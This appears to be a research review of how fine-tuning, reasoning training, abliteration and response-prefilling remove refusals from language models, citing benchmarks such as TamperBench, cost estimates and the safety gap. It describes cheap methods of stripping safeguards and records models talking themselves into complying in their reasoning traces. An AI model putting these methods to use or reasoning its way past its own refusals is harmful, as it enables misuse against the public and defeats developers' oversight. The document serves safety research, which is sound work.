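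In an Amazon study, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' refusals of 1,418 harmful prompts before and after training. They tested reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics or coding problem is right. Supervised training raised the share of harmful responses by 24.8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.2. They conclude that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning while maintaining or even improving safety.

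The average hides a good deal, however. The table below combines their results from all five sets of prompts, weighted by size.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful responses (%) | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8 to 44.1 | 13.3 to 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8 to 25.0 | 13.3 to 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement, maths | 9.8 to 13.8 | 13.3 to 16.7 |
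| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, maths | 14.5 to 16.9 | 10.0 to 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, code | 14.5 to 15.2 | Not given |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | Reinforcement, maths | 26.0 to 28.6 | 0.3 to 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, maths (GRPO) | 59.8 to 51.0 | 8.6 to 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8 to 39.4 | Unclear |

All of the average improvement comes from the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to 60% of the prompts before any reinforcement learning and so had little safety to lose. The other four became slightly less safe, by 0.6 to 4.0 points. On the largest set of 1,000 prompts, the 32B model's harmful response rate rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Overall, reinforcement learning weakened safety much less than supervised training did, but it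 still did some harm.

The 32B model also learned much less from reinforcement learning, solving one more AIME problem out of 30, whereas the supervised models solved 12 to 14 more. Cho and colleagues trained it on GSM8K, where it already scored 95.5%, so it had little left to learn. It may have kept most of its safety because the training changed it so little. The pretrained 7B model provides some evidence against this explanation, since it gained 15 points on AIME while its harmful responses rose by 2.6 points, but it had no refusal training before this.

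Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose a model can take various reasoning paths r in response to a prompt, with probability p₀(r) before training. In their model of reinforcement learning, the ideal result of training is

p(r) = p₀(r) × exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where g(r) is the chance that a path leads to a correct answer, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore makes successful paths more likely and adds no new ones. If w(r) stands for exp(g(r)/β) and s(r) for the chance that a path is safe, then

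change in safety ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

with both quantities taken over the starting model's paths. When safe and unsafe paths are equally likely to succeed, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. That is a sensible account of why reinforcement learning might be gentler than copying someone else's traces. But the formula treats each prompt separately, and in a real model all prompts share the same weights, so training on mathematics can change the response to a harmful request that never appeared in training.

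The three studies agree about supervised training on reasoning traces, and s1.1 models did badly in all of them. On reinforcement learning, Yong and Bach's results look much worse than Amazon's. The two models they list as trained only with reinforcement learning, Nemotron and UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, both had attack success rates of at least 60%. However, Nvidia built Nemotron from a distilled R1 model, so its refusals may have been weak before reinforcement learning started. That doesn't explain UniReason's result, but the low bar for success in Yong and Bach's test could account for some of the difference. None of the three studies makes a fair comparison, which would train one copy of the same chat model with supervised training and another with reinforcement learning until both reason equally well, and then compare their refusals.

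### Safety in the first few words

Researchers have proposed several reasons why harmless data weakens refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response (a token is a word or part of one). A response that begins "I can't help" will almost certainly continue as a refusal, while one that begins with the first step of a plan will probably continue with the second. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three harmless tasks, the training made its largest adjustments at these opening tokens, because the examples tend to begin with the answer. The model learns to answer immediately, and this carries over to harmful requests.

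There is good evidence that the opening of a response affects whether a model refuses. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) wrote the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer and let each model continue. Refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for recent models such as gpt-oss. Opening with a refusal can also partly restore safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) took models whose refusals had collapsed after harmless fine-tuning and started their responses with a fixed refusal phrase. This cut the attack success rate by 50% without changing the weights.

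But this can't be the full explanation even for chat models. Qi, Panda and colleagues saw large adjustments at the opening tokens on three tasks, including GSM8K, yet fine-tuning on GSM8K barely affected refusals in seven of the eight models that Cao and colleagues tested. The explanation fits reasoning models even less well. Their output opens with a trace, and in many of Yong and Bach's examples the model began its trace by noting that the request was harmful and only later drifted towards helping.

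### A broken link between detecting harm and refusing

A chat model refuses a harmful request only if its activations distinguish the request from harmless ones and that distinction leads to a refusal. Guo and colleagues call the second step safety routing and argue that harmless fine-tuning breaks it. In their experiments, attack success rates on safety-trained models rose from near zero to as much as 85.7% after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, while accuracy on science questions fell by about 10%.

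To explain the difference, they measured how sensitive the model's responses are to small changes in its weights. For each test example they computed the gradient g, which lists how much a tiny change in each weight would affect the probability of the desired response. For a harmful request, this response is a refusal. They then averaged over N examples:

F = (1/N) Σ g gᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of F is the peak sensitivity, meaning the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. Before safety training, a single direction accounted on average for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions, so refusal depends on fewer directions, and a small change along one of them can disrupt it. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the peak sensitivity for refusals in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions in a separate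 model trained on such questions.

Guo and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that safety weakens because a few unusual training examples conflict directly with it. They fine-tuned on the examples that conflicted most with safety, on those that conflicted least, and on a random selection. All three weakened refusals to a similar degree, so removing the most conflicting examples from a dataset may not help much.

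Cao and colleagues give the clearest evidence that models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after fine-tuning. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that separate the two kinds of request using a model's activations, on each chat model before fine-tuning, then applied the same probes unchanged to all 138 fine-tuned versions. If they still work, the model still represents information about harm in the same way. Retrained probes would have shown only that the information was still present somewhere.

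They read the activations at the end of the user's request and again just before the model begins its answer. At the end of the request, the probes worked as well as before in every version, even one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The more a version complied with harmful requests, the less separation remained between harmful and harmless requests at this second point (a rank correlation of −0.87). A probe for the length of the request also got worse there, so fine-tuning disturbs the activations at that point in general, but the harm probe's decline matched the loss of refusals much more closely.

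It is less clear where in the model the link breaks. Guo and colleagues place it in the last layers, partly because copying activations between a safe model and its fine-tuned version had the largest effect in the final layer. However, copying the final layer's activations nearly copies the answer itself, so a large effect there is expected wherever the break starts. In five of Cao and colleagues' eight models, the change was already visible halfway through the layers. Zhu and colleagues locate the main change in their reasoning models between roughly 54% and 72% of the way through.

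All of Cao and colleagues' tests used either chat models or reasoning models with their reasoning switched off. The closest equivalent for reasoning models comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained one probe to detect harmful requests and another to predict whether the model would refuse. After reasoning training, the first probe was still 98% accurate, but the second did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. This shows only that a simple probe can no longer predict which harmful requests the model will refuse. Zhu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model no longer acts on what it recognises, because the 7B model still failed to fulfil about 75% of the harmful requests.

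Zhu and colleagues also suggest that reasoning and safety conflict inside the model, since the direction associated with correct reasoning points slightly away from the direction associated with refusal. The evidence for this is weaker. The overlap between the two directions is small, with an average cosine of about 0.13 in magnitude, where 1 would mean complete overlap. Fine-tuning moved the 7B model's activations away from refusal in the layers that matter most, but in the 3B model the movements in different layers nearly cancelled out, even though its safety fell by about as much as the 7B model's.

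Self-jailbreaking fits quite well with the idea of a broken link between detecting harm and refusing. When the model generates a trace that labels a request illegal and then gives a reason to help, it has detected the harm but not acted on it. However, the evidence from activations and the evidence from traces come from different models, and nobody has yet shown that the same change in the weights produces both patterns.

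### Forgetting

The simplest explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose old abilities while learning new ones. *Unforgotten Safety* takes this view and tries to protect refusals with methods from continual learning, the study of how to train a model on one task after another.

Cao and colleagues' results show that the chat models they tested had not forgotten which requests are harmful, and Yong and Bach's traces make such forgetting unlikely in reasoning models. It is hard to rule out that models forget the habit of refusing, but this mostly describes the problem without explaining it. The habit also returns after training on a handful of safety examples, so the models can't have lost very much.

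One experiment by Fraser and colleagues supports a form of forgetting. They kept the questions in two harmless datasets but replaced the answers with ones written by the model they were about to fine-tune. The model ended up much less harmful after training on its own answers than after training on the original human-written ones, and with one dataset it was briefly safer than before any fine-tuning. The damage therefore depends on how far the new data pulls the model from what it already does, and fine-tuning alone is not enough to cause much of it. This could help explain why reasoning training is so damaging to a chat model, since long traces are very unlike its usual answers. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) looks at a related factor, the similarity between the original safety data and the later data.

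Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked how the weights of Qwen3-8B changed as they fine-tuned it on 5,000 everyday instructions. They compared this change with a "safety direction", the way the weights move during safety training, and a "danger direction", the way they move during training on harmful answers. The weights drifted steadily in the danger direction but hardly moved along the safety direction, whereas they should have moved backwards along it if harmless fine-tuning simply undid safety training. Some of this drift may have little to do with danger, because training on either harmful answers or everyday instructions teaches a model to answer directly.

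The model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 during most of the drift, then dropped below 1 even though the drift had slowed. A developer who checks refusals early in a fine-tune and finds only a slight decline could therefore still end up with an unsafe model.

### Using the signal that remains

If a fine-tuned model's activations still separate harmful from harmless content, software can read them and intervene when the model fails to refuse. "Any-Depth Alignment", by Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, describes a method of the same name based on this idea. Chat models see a few special tokens, called the assistant header, just before each response, which is where refusals begin during safety training. The paper reports that inserting the header again in the middle of a response brings out a strong signal of whether the text so far is harmful.

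The method comes in two versions. The first inserts the header at regular intervals and lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a side branch. If those tokens contain a refusal, the system stops the original response and gives the refusal instead. The second applies a linear probe to the activations at the inserted header instead of generating text. The probe stopped nearly all harmful responses in the models tested, including gpt-oss and a distilled R1 model, even when the researchers had started the response with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text. The first version worked less well on the distilled model, which often failed to refuse even when its activations contained a clear signal.

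Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found that the probe also still worked after harmless fine-tuning. They trained Gemma-2-9B for 1,000 steps on everyday instructions, then started its responses with 100 tokens of harmful text. The probe caught more than 99% of these responses and flagged only 0.4% of the innocent requests in XSTest. They report this fine-tuning test for Gemma-2 and Llama-2, which are chat models, so it doesn't show that the signal would survive further training of a reasoning model.

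Any-Depth Alignment would suit a company that fine-tunes an open model for its customers and wants to catch accidental damage. But its developers point out that people who run the model themselves can switch the method off like any other filter.

### The missing test

No one appears to have published a test of whether STAR-1, SafeChain or RealSafe-R1 models still refuse harmful requests after being fine-tuned on harmless tasks. The reasoning models discussed above mostly began as safety-trained chat models and lost their refusals while learning to reason. Those results don't show whether a model that received safety fine-tuning after learning to reason would lose as much from further harmless training.

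Yong and Bach come closest to testing whether safety training survives later fine-tuning. They added examples from STAR-1 to the reasoning data for s1.1-7B and trained on everything together, which kept the attack success rate low. Because they didn't train the model again afterward, the result provides little evidence about whether the safety effects would last. About 37% of the resulting model's safe responses still had self-jailbreaking in the trace, where the model justified complying before it refused. This is worrying because later training that made the model a little more compliant might be enough for such justifications to lead to harmful answers again.

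Zhang, Estornell and colleagues measured how well an added safety fine-tune holds up in a chat model, a version of Gemma-2-9B that had received extra training to refuse even after a response has begun with harmful text. With 100 tokens of harmful text already in place, the model refused 90% of the time. After 50 steps of training on everyday instructions, that fell to 10%. At most 11% of the gain from the safety training can have survived, and less if the model ever refused in this situation before that training. This test is harder than a plain harmful request, and the result may not carry over to reasoning models.

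There is some reason to expect a STAR-1 model to do better. Its reasoning traces come from DeepSeek-R1, as did those that first taught the distilled models to reason, so further training on similar mathematics traces would change it less than reasoning training changes a chat model. If the results of Fraser and colleagues apply here, a smaller change should do less damage. The experiment would also need little computing time, given how little the STAR-1 safety fine-tune itself needs.

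## How cheaply can refusals be trained away on purpose?

Anyone who can fine-tune an open-weight model can remove most of its refusals with between 50 and 1,500 harmful examples. For a small model, the computing probably costs tens of dollars. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for under $0.20, after which it followed nearly any harmful instruction. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI, so the company could at least screen their training data, but nobody can screen the data people use to fine-tune downloaded weights.

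Large open models are not much harder to change than small ones. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 chat models of five sizes, from 1B to 405B parameters, on compliant answers to 51 requests covering several kinds of harm. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of a separate set of 283 questions about biological weapons, while the fine-tuned models answered up to 95%. This broad effect from so few examples fits the earlier finding that the smallest possible LoRA add-on can teach a model to refuse.

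### TamperBench

Most studies of harmful fine-tuning use their own data, training settings and judge, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tests to 21 open models with up to 8B parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Some are base models, which have only been pretrained, and others are post-trained. Five are versions of one Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added defences against tampering.

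The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering:

- two kinds of benign fine-tuning, with and without LoRA
- three kinds of plain harmful fine-tuning: full, LoRA, and full with the data translated into French
- three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak prompt
- one attack that alters the model's internal representation of the prompt and leaves the weights alone.

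For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, the researchers made 40 training runs with different settings. They discarded any run that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10% of its original value, then chose the remaining run with the highest StrongREJECT score. Without this limit, they could have chosen a model that scored as harmful but was too damaged to be of much help to anyone. The version of Qwen3-8B with the highest StrongREJECT score under full fine-tuning, for example, had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

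All 21 models, including the five with defences, reached a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7B or 8B parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of fine-tuning method made little difference. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, with a mean score of 0.84, but ordinary harmful fine-tuning with LoRA averaged 0.81, and the weakest kind of harmful fine-tuning still averaged 0.76. A developer who blocked the best-known method would therefore gain very little.

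More data didn't help the attacker much either. Most of the damage to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct came from the first 64 harmful examples. When Hossain and colleagues increased the number from 64 to 3,000, the best scores rose from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

Larger models were no safer in a few preliminary trials. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8B models in the same families. Under jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B 0.89.

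Each worst-case score is the highest from more than 300 training runs, so a single attempt would often score lower. Scores also depend on the judge. On average across the harmful methods, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 with one StrongREJECT judge and 0.76 with another. The ability test used only 560 questions, which gives a sampling error of about 4 points either way. For a model that starts at 45%, the 10% limit on lost ability is just 4.5 points, so some of the highest-scoring runs may have lost slightly more ability than the limit allows. These problems are still far too small to suggest that the models' refusals survive deliberate retraining.

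TamperBench also measures how safe a model is after tampering, not how much safety it lost. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.90 after tampering, but it had already scored 0.64 before, so it had much less safety to lose than the Llama models.

### Why Qwen3 and Llama 3 differed

Post-trained Qwen3 models resisted harmful fine-tuning slightly better than their base versions. For Qwen3-4B, the average score across the harmful methods was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the base model. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained models ended up more harmful than the base models, clearly at 1B but only slightly at 3B and 8B. Both patterns also appeared with the second judge.

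The parts of the StrongREJECT score explain much of this. These are averages across the harmful methods:

| Model after harmful fine-tuning | Refused | Specific (1–5) | Convincing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 9% | 4.76 | 4.65 |
| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 15% | 4.60 | 4.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 10% | 4.80 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 11% | 4.73 | 4.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 10% | 4.78 | 4.71 |
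| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 10% | 4.82 | 4.75 |

Putting the Qwen3-4B figures into the StrongREJECT formula gives 0.76 and 0.84, as expected, and implies that about 60% of the difference comes from extra refusals and the rest from worse answers. At 8B the refusal rates are almost the same, so most of the remaining advantage comes from lower-quality answers.

For Llama 3, post-training improved the answers and left no additional refusals. Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from each of several models and found that Llama base models tend to continue the user's text instead of replying to it. The 1B base model did this in nine of ten cases before tampering, and fine-tuning only partly removed the tendency. The Qwen3-4B base model either replied or refused in nine of ten cases. Qwen's base models may already behave much like assistants, which would leave post-training less room to improve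 their answers. The post-trained Qwen3 models have also learned to write reasoning traces, and fine-tuning on ordinary answers could have disrupted that, but ten responses per model are too few to confirm either possibility.

The base models also show roughly how often a model refuses after harmful fine-tuning if it never had the developer's post-training. At 8B that rate is about 10%, and the post-trained models refuse 10% or 11% of the time, so almost none of the refusals that post-training added remain. Qwen3-4B kept perhaps six percentage points of its added refusals.

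### Harmful fine-tuning of reasoning models

Direct tests provide little evidence that a reasoning model's ability to think about a request before answering makes its refusals harder to train away.

In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) fine-tuned the 70B distilled version of DeepSeek R1 days after R1's release. The distilled model initially refused almost every StrongREJECT request. After jailbreak-tuning on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless examples, it scored above 80% for harmfulness and rarely refused. Although the article is about "DeepSeek R1", they tested the full 671B-parameter model only with jailbreak prompts and did not fine-tune it.

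It is less clear how well the model could still reason. One version scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests, but it had stopped reasoning altogether and its answers were much worse. The researchers therefore reported a different version, after checking by hand that its responses were usually detailed. Only some of those responses included reasoning, and the article gives no ability scores. The more damaged version had the higher harmfulness score, so that score can be misleading on its own.

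Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025), in *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek*, fine-tuned the 8B distilled model on 240 harmful examples, which raised its attack success rate on 100 test requests from 2% to 96%. The same training raised the rate for Mistral-7B, an ordinary chat model, from 8% to 78%. Safety concerns rarely appeared in the fine-tuned reasoning model's traces, and when they did, later steps overrode them. Some traces instead assigned the model a professional role, such as biomedical researcher, and it then answered as an expert. This looks a lot like the self-jailbreaking that Yong and Bach found after harmless reasoning training.

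Xu and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability amplifies the damage. That may be true, but one model from each of two families is weak evidence. Many of Mistral's failures came from misunderstanding the question, which suggests a difference in general ability. The starting rate of 2% is also hard to believe as a general measure of the 8B distilled model, because other groups had found that model far less safe on StrongREJECT. Xu and colleagues used different requests, judged the answers by hand and removed responses that misunderstood the question. The 96% rate afterwards is more credible than the size of the increase.

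*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (Halloran, 2026) makes a better comparison, pairing three reasoning models with related models that don't reason. All six received the same jailbreak-tuning on 5,000 examples, 100 of them harmful. The last column shows the average relative loss on seven tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions.

| Model | Refused before (%) | Refused after (%) | General ability lost (%) |
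|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.4 | 24.6 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking (reasoning) | 81.2 | 34.8 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 98.4 | 24.9 | 20.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 45.4 | 21.7 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5 | 50.8 | 16.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (reasoning) | 39.3 | 28.8 | 14.9 |

The reasoning models lost fewer refusals, mainly because they refused less to begin with. On average they refused 55% of requests before this training and 28% after, while the other three models went from 93% to 33%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking is a partial exception, since it started below its chat counterpart and finished above it. The pairs are also imperfect, because Halloran lists plain Qwen2.5-14B as an instruction-tuned model, although that name belongs to the base version.

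Fewer refusals did not always make the reasoning models more useful to an attacker. On a benchmark of requests for help with cyberattacks, the share of helpful answers fell from 80.5% to 60.1% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 92.7% to 88.1% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It rose from 59.0% to 82.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also became less reliable at summarising long discussions, with the share of summaries containing factual errors rising from 25% to 91%.

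These losses probably reflect this particular training data more than harmful fine-tuning in general. The other 98% of the examples were passages from books, and training on thousands of those could easily make a model worse at following instructions. Halloran also tried abliteration on the same models and found much smaller losses.

The distilled R1 models are a weak test of whether safety training survives, because they had so little of it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which went through deliberative alignment, is a much better test. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) gave the model further reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, so its share of safety kept was about zero, whatever its refusal rate was before safety training. The model kept its score on a graduate-level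 science test. The researchers worked at OpenAI and used its training system, so this doesn't show that an amateur could get the same result. But it is strong evidence that deliberative alignment does not protect a model from a skilled team.

None of these studies applied harmful fine-tuning to a STAR-1, SafeChain or RealSafe-R1 model. Those safety fine-tunes are much smaller than OpenAI's, so they would probably not resist it any better.

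### What the removal costs

The rows marked "history" describe work from before 2025, on closed models that customers could fine-tune.

| Model | Harmful examples | Effect on refusals | Ability kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (history, 2023) | 10, for under $0.20 | Followed nearly any harmful instruction | Not given | Qi, Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-4o (history, 2024) | 2% of the training data | Refusals down by up to 95.8% | Not given | Described by Halloran |
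| Llama 3 chat models, 1B–405B | 51 | Requests answered: usually under 5%, then up to 95% | Knowledge intact; trivia answers mostly 10–30 points worse | Dombrowski and colleagues |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 64 | StrongREJECT score of 0.93 afterwards | Not given | Hossain and colleagues |
| Undefended models, 7B–8B | 1,350 | Worst-case StrongREJECT score of 0.86–0.90 | At least 90% of MMLU-Pro score | Hossain and colleagues |
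| Six models, 4B–14B, three of them reasoning models | 100 | Average refusal rate: 74%, then 31% | Average loss of 13% | Halloran |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 240 | Attack success rate: 2%, then 96% | Not measured | Xu and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 1,500 | Refused nearly everything, then scored above 80% for harmfulness | Not measured; some reasoning remained | Murphy and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | Not given | Refusals near 0% afterwards | Science score maintained | Wallace and colleagues |

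The recent studies in the table report how many examples were used to remove refusals but not what it cost. The STAR-1 safety fine-tune allows a rough estimate. Training an 8B model on 1,000 examples took six GPU-hours, which costs $12 to $24 at a rental price of $2 to $4 an hour. Harmful fine-tuning on a similar number of examples should cost about the same, and less with LoRA. Forty runs, as in TamperBench, would cost roughly $500 to $1,000.

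Adding refusals and removing them differ most in how much work it takes to prepare the data. The STAR-1 team sifted more than half a million requests to get its 1,000 examples, while the team that removed refusals from Llama 3 needed 51 examples. Safety data takes more work because it has to teach a model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which isn't necessary for removing refusals.

Bigger models need more hardware, but not an unusual amount. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate that their software can handle models up to about 300B parameters on a single server with eight graphics cards. They also fine-tuned the 405B model by storing it at lower precision.

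The skill required is harder to estimate. Someone who picks poor settings can end up with a model that agrees to everything but can't reason, as happened with one of the R1 versions, and a beginner may not notice the problem. But only one person has to succeed, because if they upload the model, anyone can download it.

### The safety gap

A model that has lost its refusals can do only as much harm as its abilities allow. Dombrowski and colleagues use the term *safety gap* for how much more dangerous capability a model shows once its safeguards are removed.

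To estimate the gap, they measure two things separately. The first is the compliance rate c, the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. The second is its accuracy a on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. The model's effective dangerous capability is the product a × c. Removing refusals hardly changed a, so

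safety gap ≈ a × (c after removal − c before removal)

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model to about 85% for the largest. If harmful fine-tuning raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both, the gap (the rise in compliance multiplied by accuracy) would be 0.50 for the small model and 0.77 for the large one. These figures understate the contrast between the models, because guessing among the four options would score 25%. Counting only accuracy above chance, the gap is 0.27 for the small model and twice that, 0.54, for the large one.

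With their safeguards on, nearly all the Llama 3 models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, because they rarely complied, which hid the larger models' greater knowledge. The Qwen2.5 family showed the same widening gap. A developer who tests only the version it plans to release could easily conclude that a 405B model is no more dangerous than a 1B model. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, the public safety reports for leading open models in early 2025 showed no sign that developers had tested the models with the safeguards removed.

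The product is a crude measure. It assumes that a model that can answer multiple-choice questions correctly can also give useful help with a dangerous task, which takes much more than recall. It also leaves out the damage fine-tuning does to written answers. On harmless trivia, fine-tuned Llama 3 models typically lost 10 to 30 points of answer quality, although their multiple-choice scores stayed the same. Larger models lost less, so correcting for this loss would make the gap grow even faster with size.

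### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues also describe in detail the attacker-style tests in biology and computer security that OpenAI's model card summarises. They assume an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who can't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is for adding dangerous skills, which was harder than removing the refusals.

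For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, some of which a novice would struggle to assemble. On one test with open-ended questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, not because it lacked knowledge. The modified model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, but it did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

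The researchers compared the modified gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that didn't refuse. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's open model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

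In computer security, the training achieved very little. The model improved slightly on professional-level hacking challenges, but by less than the margin of error, and o3 matched or beat every version of it. On simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. The released gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. In the formula above, c was already at its maximum, so the gap was zero. The model fell short because it used its tools and time poorly. The researchers estimate that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones.

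OpenAI used these results in deciding to release the model, so it had an interest in how they came out. The paper lists several reasons a real attacker might do better, including the small amount of training data, the simple tools and the lack of further pretraining. One comparison probably makes gpt-oss look worse than it should, because the team did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm, and those models might also have improved.

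A more basic problem with comparing a model to its rivals, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, is that small increases in danger can add up. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last open release, open models could pass the High threshold without any single release looking reckless, so developers also need absolute tests.

### Stronger models

The gpt-oss result was reassuring because the model's ability was limited, but that reassurance will go out of date quickly. Wallace and colleagues warned in August 2025 that even small open models might eventually reach the High threshold. Some closed models were already near it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Open models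 are only months behind closed ones, and an open release can't rely on safeguards outside the weights.

Some strong open models may have few refusals to train away. In July 2026, British and American government institutes jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The trade outlet Forkast reported that the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations "without pushback". If K3 typically responds this way, harmful fine-tuning would add little cyber risk, because anyone who can run the model can already get this help.

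Running the model is expensive, though. The weights Moonshot released on 27 July contain 2.8 trillion parameters and take up about 1.56 terabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte graphics cards has 640 gigabytes of graphics memory, so just loading the model would take three such servers. For the largest open models, hardware is probably a bigger obstacle to misuse than refusals are.

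## Does deleting a refusal direction work on reasoning models?

Deleting a refusal direction removes most refusals from open reasoning models, as it does from chat models. The results vary more, though, and the edited models may lose more of their ability.

### What a refusal direction is

Suppose a model's activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, so that each activation is a point on a map, with the first number giving its distance east and the second its distance north. If harmful requests, which the model refuses, land at (4, 3) and harmless requests, which it answers, land at (0, 3), then east is the refusal direction. Deleting this direction means setting the first number of every activation to zero. Harmful requests then also land at (0, 3), so the model answers them.

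Real refusal directions rarely line up with a single coordinate. Suppose that refused requests land at (4, 3) and answered ones at (1, 2), so the refusal direction is (3, 1). Removing it moves both kinds of request to (−0.5, 1.5). The model can no longer use that direction to distinguish them, but the second number has also changed, from 2 to 1.5 for the harmless request. If the model uses that number for arithmetic, its arithmetic may get worse. The damage abliteration does to other abilities therefore depends on what else the direction encodes.

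The idea dates from 2024, when Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. According to Young's *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), they tested 13 chat models and found that adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse, while removing the direction suppressed refusal. Removing it each time the model runs has the same effect as building the change permanently into the weights. A related technique, steering, pushes activations a fixed distance along the direction. In the first example, pushing six steps west would move the harmful request from (4, 3) to (−2, 3), well past the harmless ones.

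### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

A chat model has to decide whether to refuse before it writes its first word, so there is one obvious place to intervene. But a reasoning model could decide before its reasoning trace, during it, or just before its answer.

To find out which, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied the 8B and 7B distilled R1 models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They collected 1,946 requests, some clearly harmful and some borderline. Each model wrote five traces per request and five answers per trace. If traces had no influence, the answers that followed a single trace would vary as much as the answers to the same request across all traces. In all four models they varied much less, and in gpt-oss-20b the trace settled the outcome almost completely. Attempts at the same request differ only in the text the model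 has written so far, so the wording of the trace must be affecting the decision. (Some requests drew a refusal every time, and for those the test can't show when the model decided.)

The researchers then took requests whose outcome depended heavily on the trace, cut each trace off after every sentence, and had the model continue from each cut ten times. With the 8B distilled model, the outcome was often settled within the first sentence, while with gpt-oss-20b it became clear more gradually.

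Small differences in that first sentence could reverse the outcome. For a request about identity theft, the distilled model refused all 15 times when its trace began with a statement that someone was asking about the subject. When the trace began as if the question were the model's own, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.98. The same two openings had nearly the same effect on the 7B model distilled from the same teacher.

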